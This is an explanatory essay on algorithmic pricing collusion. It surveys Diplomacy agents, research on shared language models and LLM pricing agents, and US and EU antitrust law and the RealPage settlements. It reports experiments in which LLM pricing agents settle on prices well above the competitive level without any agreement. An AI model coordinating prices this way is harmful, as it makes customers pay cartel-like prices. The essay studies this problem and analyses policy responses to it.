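Researchers have already built agents that plan as if every player had the same anchor. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced a planning method called piKL and tested it in the seven-player game Diplomacy. They first trained a policy to imitate human players. On each turn, the agent lists up to 30 likely moves for each player and estimates how well each combination would turn out. It then adjusts all seven players' policies to one another, penalising each player for departing from the imitation policy. The policies approach an equilibrium in which, as in the two-firm example, each player does as well as possible given the others' policies and its own penalty.

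The human anchor was meant to make the agent compatible with people. Bakhtin and colleagues note that two agents trained separately, and equally well, can each look very weak among copies of the other because they have settled on incompatible ways of playing. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that anchoring separately trained pricing agents to a common price history would help them keep colluding when they change partners.

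With an anchor strength of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against six imitators. With a strength of 0.001, it beat unanchored planning by about 5% on score and 6% on predicting human moves, so a mild anchor didn't make it play worse. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for unanchored planning and 7.9% for imitation.

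The later agent from Bakhtin and colleagues used a much stronger anchor on the opening turn than afterwards, to make its openings as varied as people's. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent was which. They disagreed about how well it cooperated, but one wrote that it "signals alliances in very human ways", for example by ordering its units to support another player's units. An expert also criticised an agent trained without human data for ignoring vindictiveness. In one game, it kept playing as if a neighbour would not attack.

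The human habits that survived were therefore mostly conventions, such as openings and signals. Many human blunders disappeared, as the odds rule would predict, because they lose points.

Cicero extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It planned with piKL, using an anchor that predicted human moves from both the conversation and the board. According to Meta AI, which built Cicero, the plan then controlled a language model that wrote messages telling other players what Cicero intended and proposing moves to them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. English is itself a convention, and Cicero had to learn it from people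 because agents talking only to each other would almost certainly not have invented it.

In Diplomacy, everyone affected by an alliance is a player and can form another alliance against it. When two sellers' agents coordinate, the customers affected are not players, so the coordination that makes a shared anchor useful in Diplomacy can make it harmful in a market.

### One model advising two sellers

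The agents in the two-firm example choose their prices independently. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) instead considers two sellers whose prices are correlated because they follow the advice of the same language model. In each round the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which is the same for both sellers. The probability of the high-price mode, θ, measures the model's leaning towards high prices. The model recommends a high or a low price to each seller, and each recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity.

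Each seller earns 2*r* if both price high and 2 if both price low. If one undercuts, it earns 2 + *r* and the other earns *r*. Because *r* is between 1 and 2, a seller always earns more by undercutting, as in the two-firm example. With *r* at 1.5, the four profits are, in that order, 3, 2, 3.5 and 1.5.

The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if sellers who received high recommendations earned more on average than those who received low ones, and lowers it otherwise. Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and ρ is 0.85. Sellers with a high recommendation earn 2.62 on average and those with a low one earn 2.38, because a seller told to price high usually has a rival who got the same advice. Retraining therefore makes the model lean further towards high prices. If ρ is only 0.7, sellers get conflicting advice more often. The averages become 2.37 and 2.63,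 and retraining shifts the model towards low prices.

Cao and Hu prove that the critical fidelity is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

which is about 0.789 when *r* is 1.5. Below it, repeated retraining leads to competitive prices whatever the model's original leaning. Above it, competitive and collusive prices are both stable. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 ends up always in the low-price mode, and one that starts above 0.154 settles at 0.846. The sellers then receive a high recommendation about 74% of the time. With perfect fidelity, the model ends up always recommending the high price unless θ starts at exactly zero.

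Each retraining adds a multiple of the profit difference to the log-odds of θ, which is the odds rule with the reference reset to the latest model every time. When the reward gap is fixed and nonzero, enough resets remove the first reference's influence. Here the gap is the profit difference, which depends on θ, so the original leaning can decide the final outcome however many times the provider retrains. If a model learned from business writing to lean towards high prices, retraining on market results could entrench that leaning instead of correcting it.

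These results assume very large batches of data. With small batches, chance can push a model across the boundary between the two outcomes. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of four batch sizes, starting from θ at 0.5 with a fidelity of 0.85:

| Rounds of data per retraining | Runs that ended in collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 64 | 100% |

They point out that major providers release large updates only every 6 to 12 months, which makes the batches large. Firms also tend to want consistent pricing advice, so they reduce the randomness in a model's output, which raises its fidelity. Neither practice is meant to produce collusion.

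The retraining in this model leads to the wrong conclusion about which price earns an individual seller more. It compares rounds in which the rival probably priced high with rounds in which the rival probably priced low, and attributes the difference in earnings to the seller's own price. A provider that estimated what a seller would earn by changing its price while the rival's stayed the same would find that undercutting is more profitable, and would retrain the AI model towards low prices.

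The theory also needs the mode to vary from round to round while remaining common to both sellers. Separate queries to a chatbot don't share their random draws, so the common variation would have to come from something in both sellers' prompts, such as the season or a rise in costs. Without it, the sellers' choices would be independent, as in the two-firm example, and low prices would always look better. Cao and Hu list other simplifications, including having only two sellers and giving the model no price history with each query. Their June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, says that anything that weakens the link between the model's leaning and actual prices pushes the market towards competition. Examples are using several AI providers, adding noise to the advice, and having sellers follow it less often.

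### When the competing agents differ

Fish and colleagues found that copies of one language model often price above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this effect remains when the sellers are not identical. They used the same market, with most of the agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95, so profit in the next round counted almost as much as profit now, and short-sighted agents a factor of zero. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

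| Competing sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees rival's prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | never |
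| Patient agent and Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% | never |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | never |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and data access weaken collusion, but a difference in model size does not. The conclusion about patience goes a little beyond the results, because the mixed pair's 10% is close to the midpoint between the two matched pairs and may reflect less patience overall rather than the mismatch. The data-access result has a similar problem, because the experiment included no pair in which neither agent saw its rival's prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, hiding rivals' prices from both agents also lowered prices.

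The agents of different sizes took more than twice as long to settle but ended at almost the same price as the identical pair. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held its price fairly steady, and its output mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. But DeepSeek had trained both models to imitate its R1 model, so they probably shared many of its tendencies, and the result doesn't show that unrelated models would collude as easily. In Lee's experiment, four firms using models from different companies earned little more than the competitive profit.

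The figures for three or more sellers need correcting because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. Three sellers charged exactly the price a three-firm cartel would choose. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but customers still paid well above the competitive level. The 15% figure may be an underestimate because it uses the lowest price offered in the last round.

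Keppo and colleagues also ran a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. In half the conditions, they added an instruction to avoid collusion but didn't explain how to do so. The table gives average prices.

| GPT-5-mini agents | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
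| One sees rival's prices, one doesn't | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Two short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Without the instruction, two patient agents charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92. With it, they charged barely more than the product's cost of 1.00, far below the competitive price. Customers would welcome that, but a firm would lose nearly all its profit. The agents seem to have overcorrected. GPT-5-mini may also be poor at finding a profitable price, since the two short-sighted agents priced near cost without any instruction. Still, one sentence in a prompt can override any tendency towards high prices that the model picked up in training. Keppo and colleagues caution that firms may have no incentive to add such a sentence, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

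### Is a shared model always harmful?

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain kind, such as all hiring in an industry. Critics worry that it will shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it is less of a problem than critics think. They focus on hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The employers can't all hire the same favourite, so the runner-up gets the next job.

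Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would still concentrate the harm on one group if it were so biased that it ranked everyone in that group last. But if no available algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude the whole group, whereas a combination of separate ones might. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix with only one algorithm to inspect. They also reject the objection that monoculture leaves applicants with too little control over their prospects, because some considerations about control favour a single algorithm.

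Hedden and Raghavan take a third objection more seriously, which is that several equally good algorithms together contain more information than any one of them and are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidate a chance. One large algorithm that combined all the algorithms could do at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

A shared anchor can also hurt the agents themselves. *The Symmetry Trap* (2026) examines games in which players do best by choosing differently, as when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and one needs to give way. Identical agents that learn in the same way can't settle on who goes first. They both end up choosing at random, and both do worse than if they had taken different roles. A small difference between the agents is not always enough to fix this.

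The best argument in defence of monoculture relies on a fixed number of jobs, so it doesn't carry over to pricing, where the gains from trade aren't fixed. In the two-firm example, moving from low to high prices raises the firms' combined profit from 0.446 to 0.674, while the share of customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%. Some customers pay more, and nobody replaces those who stop buying. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), which Raghavan co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion about prices. It models firms that set a separate price for each customer using similar data or similar pretrained models, and finds that consumers are worse off the more closely the firms' predictions agree.

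## Is parallel pricing unlawful when nobody agreed to it?

Parallel pricing without an agreement is usually lawful in the United States. If two firms train pricing agents separately and both agents end up charging the monopoly price, customers pay what they would pay a cartel, but the main federal law against price fixing applies only when firms have made an agreement. EU law covers slightly more conduct. In both places, the firms' knowledge of each other's plans matters more than how high their prices are.

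### Why US law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolisation, which one firm can commit alone, but only if it dominates its market. Four firms that each keep prices high because they expect the others to do the same can escape both sections.

In the cigarette case *American Tobacco* (1946), none of the three largest companies had enough of the market to count as a monopolist, according to *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, a set of teaching notes. Together they had 91% of it in 1931 and still had 68% in 1939, but prosecutors could add up the shares only by proving a conspiracy. They had no document or witness to an agreement, but the Supreme Court let the jury infer one from how the companies behaved.

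An agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken. Two bakers have agreed if one asks "shall we both charge £5.50?" and the other nods, but not if one raises its price hoping the other will follow, and it does. Lawyers call the second case conscious parallelism, and many use the term interchangeably with tacit collusion. Competition Policy International (2018) argues that conscious parallelism is broader. For example, two bakers that watch each other and both raise prices when flour gets more expensive are pricing in parallel, but they may still be competing as hard as before.

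### How much proof is enough?

In 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from later showing the chains' best films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double bill. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less. Nobody could prove that the distributors had talked to one another, but with minor exceptions they imposed both conditions in the same four cities and rejected a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

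In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors because a distributor that acted alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business, the conditions they imposed broke radically with past practice, and none of them called as a witness an executive who would have known about a deal. The Court added that it didn't need to find an agreement among the distributors. It was enough that each joined the plan knowing the others had received the same invitation. For firms that share a software vendor, this is the most important part of the ruling.

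Fifteen years later, in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Court held that parallel behaviour is evidence from which a jury may infer an agreement, but is not an offence in itself. The Crest, a new cinema about six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked the same eight distributors for first-run films, and all eight refused. Each distributor said that the Crest would compete with downtown cinemas the distributor already supplied, and that an exclusive licence made no sense for a cinema that could draw on only a tenth as many people. The jury believed them, and the Court upheld the verdict.

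*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) made it harder for weak conspiracy cases to reach a jury. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to drive them out of the market by selling at a loss in the United States. The Court doubted that anyone would lose money for so long with so little prospect of recovering it. It required plaintiffs to present evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and stronger evidence where the alleged plan makes little economic sense.

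*Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) dealt directly with tacit collusion, although under a law against price discrimination rather than section 1. Liggett, a small cigarette maker that sold cheap generics, alleged that a larger rival had sold its own generics below cost to force Liggett's prices up and protect the industry's high margins on branded cigarettes. The Court ruled against Liggett because the evidence didn't show that the manufacturers could have coordinated well enough afterwards to recover the rival's losses. It also described conscious parallelism as "not in itself unlawful", a phrase later courts have relied on.

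Plaintiffs now have to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can see any internal documents. The U.S. Supreme Court set this requirement in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), partly because searching a company's records is so expensive. After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, customers had sued the regional telephone companies for obstructing newcomers and staying out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case, reasoning that each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and that former monopolists might naturally stay where they were. Justice Stevens objected that the conduct fitted an agreement equally well and that the companies should at least have had to answer the charge.

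His objection is stronger when software sets the prices. The best evidence about why an agent charges a high price is in its training data, prompts and logs, all held by the firm. Customers may need that evidence to learn whether there was an agreement to allege.

Plaintiffs can fail even with full access to the records. Between 2005 and 2008, four American mobile carriers that sold 90% of the country's text messaging raised the price of a single message from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents, while their costs fell. The customers' complaint survived a motion to dismiss, and in three years of searching records they found an email in which a T-Mobile employee called a price rise "colusive". In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, still refused them a trial. The same employee had earlier written that T-Mobile didn't have to follow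 the other carriers, which suggests it hadn't promised to. The carriers also hadn't raised their prices in step, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint.

Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, concluded that the evidence fitted independent decisions just as well as an agreement. The customers who still paid per message sent so few that they might hardly notice a few extra cents. He added that an employee's use of the word "collusion" proves little unless it refers to an agreement.

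### What counts as a plus factor?

A plus factor is evidence, beyond the parallel conduct itself, that makes an agreement more likely than independent action. Courts have no fixed list of plus factors and no formula for combining them. The main ones appear in the cases above.

| Plus factor | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals joined in | Film distributors risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business | Each firm guessed correctly that the others would follow |
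| A sudden, complex change by several firms at once | Carriers allegedly adopted the same pricing structure and then raised prices by a third | One firm led and the others copied it |
| Private contact between rivals | An AT&T executive wrote that carriers tended to give each other a "heads up" before major moves | They discussed something else, and price rises came much later |
| A market that suits a cartel | Four carriers sold 90% of text messages | A market with few sellers also suits tacit collusion |
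| Prices that rise while costs fall | The price of a text message | Each firm expected its customers to stay |

Market structure and falling costs are weak evidence on their own because they don't distinguish a cartel from tacit collusion. Evidence of contact between rivals is more useful, and sometimes the contact itself amounts to an agreement. In *Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes gave rivals their latest prices on request, expecting the same in return. The Supreme Court treated this practice as an agreement to exchange information, although every firm remained free to set its own prices.

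Courts may also have become stricter about proof of an agreement since *Text Messaging*. *Collusion Competition* (2021) argues that a ruling on makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, made an agreement harder to prove, and that this fits poorly with Posner's opinions on the value of circumstantial evidence.

Research on pricing algorithms could make these cases even harder. In the simulations described earlier, programs often reached high prices without an agreement or an example to copy, which makes the defendants' innocent explanation more believable.

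### Should tacit collusion be illegal?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of the agreement requirement in 1962. A firm with few rivals can't sensibly set a price without considering how they will respond. A court that outlawed this would have to order the firm to ignore its rivals, and so to behave irrationally. Turner thought that if such markets needed a remedy, it should be a change to their structure, such as breaking up the firms.

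Posner disagreed in 1969, arguing that courts can punish tacit collusion as they punish a cartel, using economic evidence to detect it. He reasoned that no firm is forced to keep its prices high. One seller in effect makes an offer by holding its price up, and the others accept by doing the same. If they risked a penalty for this, they could choose to undercut each other instead.

By the time of *Text Messaging* he had changed his mind. His main objection there was that a seller could not know what price it may charge. It might have to prove that its price only covered its costs plus a reasonable profit, which would turn antitrust courts into utility regulators. A newcomer that charged the going price would be breaking the law, so fewer firms might enter the markets that most need them. Courts would also have to decide how hard firms must try to win each other's inattentive customers.

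The opinion was partly a reply to Louis Kaplow, another Harvard law professor, who argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that tacit collusion should violate section 1. He reasoned that customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked. He also argued that a law requiring proof of communication is most lenient in markets where firms can coordinate without communicating, and those may be the markets where high prices last longest. Kaplow thought that fines and damages could deter firms without a court having to write an order about prices.

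Kaplow's argument answers Turner's objection better than it answers Posner's later one. A judge can fine a firm without drafting an impossible instruction, but the firm still has to know in advance what it could be fined for. Judges would also make mistakes. Posner described the carriers' behaviour as at most tacit collusion, while Competition Policy International argues that it wasn't collusive pricing even in a broad sense.

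### Could a court tell software how to price?

Turner's objection assumes a human manager, who can't forget a rival's price or ignore future profits. A developer can build a pricing agent that does both. In Calvano and colleagues' market, programs with no memory of the last round earned little more than the competitive profit, and Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted DeepSeek agents charged exactly the competitive price.

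An order could let an agent keep watching its rivals but require it to choose whatever price earns the most today, taking the rival's latest price as given. Suppose both bakeries in the earlier example start at £5.50 and their agents follow this rule. The next day each charges £4.38, then £4.09, then £4.02, and they soon reach the competitive price of £4. The court never has to calculate that price, so the rule partly answers Posner's question about what a seller may charge.

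The rule has drawbacks. The firm has to estimate demand, and it could skew the estimate to justify a higher price. It would also have to give up harmless longer-term plans, such as charging low prices in the first week to win regular customers.

The rule isn't enough for an anchored agent. The agents in the two-firm example already considered only a single round, but their anchors still kept prices high. An order that covered the agent's goal but not its anchor would leave most of the harm in place. Hiding rivals' prices isn't reliable either, because some programs without access to them still settle on high prices.

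Plain-language instructions are riskier, as GPT-5-mini's overreaction to an instruction against collusion showed. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents built on Google's Gemini choose how much of two products to make. When the prompt told the agents to dominate the market and undercut their competitor, they partly specialised in different products by the fifth round. When it used neutral wording about efficiency, they split the market completely after two rounds. This was a small, informal test, and specialising isn't always collusive. But it suggests that a court couldn't predict an instruction's effect by reading it, and would need the firm to test it in simulation.

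Turner's claim that no firm could obey such an order is therefore much weaker for software. This is an argument for changing the law, but under the present rule a court can't impose a remedy until it has found an agreement.

### How Europe treats coordination short of an agreement

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes concerted practices from tacit collusion, although the category sounds wide enough to include it.

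The European Commission fined wood pulp producers that announced their prices to customers every quarter, often at nearly the same time and the same level. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice annulled most of that decision. It held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if concertation is the sole plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the Court had found other explanations. Buyers wanted early notice of prices, and news travelled fast enough in the market for each producer to respond quickly to the others.

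In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies messaged them to announce a 3% limit on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but had to take extra steps to do so. The EU Court of Justice held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. But an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

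An American court could reach a similar result under *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors also accepted a plan they knew others had received. The practical difference is that a European firm may have to explain itself if it learns of such a plan and says nothing.

### When each firm trains on public prices

Suppose several firms independently decide to anchor their pricing agents to the market's published price history. The history shows high prices, and the agents keep them high. Under *Theatre Enterprises* and *Twombly*, customers who sued and could prove only this would lose. *Wood Pulp* suggests the same result in Europe. If the old prices came from a cartel that has since ended, copying them probably wouldn't make a firm part of that cartel, because the firm never joined anyone's plan.

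The plaintiffs' best plus factor might be the anchor. In the two-firm example, a firm could earn more by removing its anchor while its rival kept one. A firm that knows this and keeps its anchor seems to be acting against its own interest, much as the film distributors did. But an anchor also protects against flawed rewards, and developers use it in many products unrelated to pricing. That is the kind of independent business reason that persuaded the jury in *Theatre Enterprises*. An email in which a firm offered to keep its anchor if its rival did the same would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' case, because it would be evidence of an agreement.

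### When every firm licenses the same model

The Ninth Circuit addressed this arrangement in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Visitors to Las Vegas sued several hotel operators on the Strip that had licensed pricing software called GuestRev. The software recommended room prices at least daily and could post them automatically. Its vendor, Cendyn, allegedly advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Only hotel employees with permission could override them.

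One of the visitors' two original claims alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which rivals (the spokes) agree with one another through a common partner (the hub). The trial judge found too little to suggest that the hotels had agreed, and the visitors dropped their appeal on that point. The hotels had adopted the software over about ten years, starting in 2004, which looks quite different from eight distributors answering one letter.

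The remaining claim was that the separate licences together raised prices. The visitors wanted the court to apply the rule of reason, under which judges weigh an agreement's actual effect on competition. The Ninth Circuit held that the claim failed before that stage because the licences obliged hotels to pay for software but didn't restrict how they competed for guests. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several of its hotel clients might learn the same thing about their guests and charge more as a result, but each would still want to win business from the others.

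The comparison leaves out one way a shared model can do harm. In Cao and Hu's theory, retraining a shared model on its users' results can raise prices even though each seller still has an incentive to undercut the others. A test that covers only whether the licence restricts the hotels or weakens their incentive to compete wouldn't detect this.

The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling exempts a class of agreements from the rule of reason, despite an expert consensus that shared pricing software can raise prices and facilitate collusion. In November 2025, the court declined to rehear the case, according to *Algorithmic Collusion* (Schaeffer, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at Milbank.

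Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) summarises a different theory from federal agencies, which had argued that when a vendor proposes collective action, a firm can accept the invitation by signing up. The agencies also argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ.

This is the reasoning of *Interstate Circuit*, and *Gibson* does not rule it out, because the court assumed that the hotels had no agreement among themselves. A vendor that told every hotel "this works if you all follow it", and named the others it had approached, would give plaintiffs a much better case. Hotels that agreed to follow the recommendations would be fixing prices even if each could still override them. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control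 of its prices. That question matters more for an autonomous agent than for software that only makes recommendations.

### When the vendor trains on everyone's private data

The riskiest of the three arrangements for the firms is one in which they send the vendor their current private prices and sales, and each knows that the vendor trains one model on all of it. The visitors in *Gibson* never alleged that Cendyn pooled or shared confidential data, and the court noted that its analysis might have changed if they had.

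Plaintiffs could argue that the firms agreed to exchange information, as the box makers did, because each firm shares its secrets expecting advice based on its rivals' secrets. Each firm's knowledge that the secrets are pooled also helps plaintiffs, because it resembles the distributors' knowledge that all eight had received the letter. A European authority could cite *Eturas* to argue that a firm that knew about the pooling and kept using the model had joined a concerted practice.

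The firms would reply that nobody saw a rival's data. The box makers learned one another's actual prices, whereas these firms receive only a recommendation. The economic difference may be small, because an agent anchored to a model of everyone's private prices can recommend prices close to them without revealing any. Whether courts will treat training on private prices as a form of exchange is less settled.

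Proving an exchange of information wouldn't be enough to win the case. According to *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, lawyers now read *Container Corp.* as condemning an exchange of information that materially harms competition on price, or as allowing courts to infer price fixing from an exchange meant to stabilise prices. Three justices dissented because box prices had been falling and the government hadn't shown that they would have fallen faster without the exchange. Customers of the pooled model would similarly have to estimate what prices would have been without it.

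How the software uses data can decide the outcome. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Yardi, which sells rent-setting software, won in a California court after the judge accepted evidence from its source code that the program couldn't share clients' sensitive information. They consider current, confidential data from competitors riskier than public or old data, and the Justice Department's proposed settlement with Yardi's competitor RealPage also focuses on non-public data.

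### Industry custom is a weaker defence in negligence

Antitrust law is unusually lenient toward harmful conduct that everyone in an industry adopts independently. Negligence law, which covers careless injury and damage, is stricter. In March 1928, two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were caught in a gale off New Jersey and lost the coal barges they were towing. Radio forecasts would have warned them to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply receivers.

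In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that courts must have the final say on what care requires because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

The same reasoning would apply to a driving agent anchored to people who roll through stop signs. If the agent hit a pedestrian while doing so, its maker couldn't escape liability just by showing that 99.5% of drivers do the same or that other carmakers use similar data, although both facts might count as evidence of what is reasonable. The availability of a better reference, such as recordings of drivers who stop, would count against the maker, just as the available radio counted against the tug owners.

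Customers who overpay usually can't use this rule, because negligence law mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property, not for high prices. They have to rely on antitrust law, where a firm's best defence is often that it followed the industry's practice without consulting anyone.

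## What do courts and legislatures let a pricing model learn from?

Courts and legislatures in the United States have begun to restrict what a pricing model can learn from its users' competitors. The most detailed rules come from settlements with landlords and with a company that supplies their pricing software. They limit the age and geographic detail of training data, and ban some features that keep rents from falling. These rules come close to regulating the model's anchor, but they depend mainly on whose data a firm uses and how old the data are. A firm can therefore comply and still train its model on prices that were too high.

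### The case against RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued it under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. According to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the department alleged that the software "replaces competition with coordination" by giving landlords near real-time recommendations based on their competitors' private data.

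Renters also brought a class action. RealPage denied their claims, arguing that landlords can always reject a recommendation and that the software recommends cuts as well as increases. Landlords in that case agreed to pay a total of $141.8 million and to stop giving RealPage private data for use in competitors' recommendations.

RealPage and the Justice Department filed an agreed judgment in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and there was no trial to establish whether its software had raised rents.

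### What RealPage's models may learn

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for training a model and for running it. Both sets of rules cover private data from other owners' buildings, such as signed rents, unadvertised discounts and occupancy. RealPage may train on such data only under these conditions:

- The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force. Leases in a database copy at least 16 months old don't count as still in force, even if the tenant hasn't left.
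- Data on rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew once the landlord has approved a renewal offer. RealPage can't use them to calculate a market rent or to rank a building's rents against its market.
- Models trained on the data can't identify geographic effects more specific than nationwide. Three named models, which predict applications and renewals, may go down to the level of a state.

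RealPage has 180 days to retrain any model that doesn't comply.

The judgment bans the software almost entirely from using other owners' private data when it runs, however old the data are. The main exception is for a building that has less than two years of its own records and whose owner has no comparable building to borrow data from. RealPage may then fill the gap with another owner's data, but the data must come from a different urban area, and RealPage can't use them for two competing buildings in the same area.

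A related rule bars RealPage from using the same synthetic curve for differently owned buildings in one urban area. Synthetic curves are demand or supply curves that RealPage creates without any lease records or private data. The rule is probably meant to prevent the problem with a shared anchor, where competitors start with the same assumptions and arrive at similar rents. It can't be meant to protect confidentiality, because the curves contain no private data.

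### Features that hold rents up

Some pricing software limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, which works like an anchor to yesterday's rent. The limit can also act as a ratchet. If it allows increases of 5% a day but cuts of only 1%, it takes five days to undo a single 5% increase.

The RealPage judgment requires equal percentage limits up and down, which each landlord can adjust. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall as far below the software's market range as they can rise above it. The software can't reduce a building's target number of leases, except for rounding, so it can't recommend leaving more apartments empty to support higher rents. If it accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must set its own limits. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.

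Equal limits remove the ratchet but don't make the starting rent competitive. But a moving anchor like this does less lasting damage than a fixed one. With a limit of 1% a day, a bakery's price could still fall from £5.50 to £4 in 32 days if the rest of the software rated the lower price as better.

A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance with the judgment for three years. The monitor can inspect the software's code and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how they determine rents. The monitor's reports are confidential outside legal proceedings involving the government, so customers who sue won't get this evidence through the judgment. The judgment lasts seven years, or as few as four if the government decides it is no longer needed.

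### Stricter terms for two landlords

The settlements with two of RealPage's co-defendants look stricter. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, a property manager, took effect in March. The same court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) settles nine states' claims against LivCor, a landlord with its own pricing software. The parties filed it in June, and it includes a $7 million payment to the states.

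| | RealPage | Greystar | LivCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on competitors' private data | Allowed after 12 months, with limits | Banned at any age | Banned at any age |
| Training on pooled private data from buildings the company runs for different owners | Same limits as for competitors' data | Banned | Allowed, except for rents, discounts and occupancy |
| Price floors or limits on cuts in outside software | Limits on daily changes must be equal in both directions | Banned unless Greystar or the building's owner chooses them | Banned unless LivCor chooses them |

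The bans on training are weaker than they look because both landlords may use software that meets the terms of RealPage's judgment, even if it breaks the stricter rules that apply to them. Either landlord can therefore still license a model trained on competitors' year-old data.

Greystar must also stop using other owners' private data that it already holds. But the judgment exempts the rents set at Greystar's buildings while they used RealPage's software. The exception is practical, because a landlord can hardly avoid knowing its own rents. It also lets Greystar's next pricing model learn from those rents, even if the software raised them.

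### Can old rents keep new rents high?

An age limit on data determines which year's rents a pricing model learns from. If rents were above the competitive level both this year and last year, using older data doesn't remove the problem, because an agent anchored to last year's rents could keep new rents too high.

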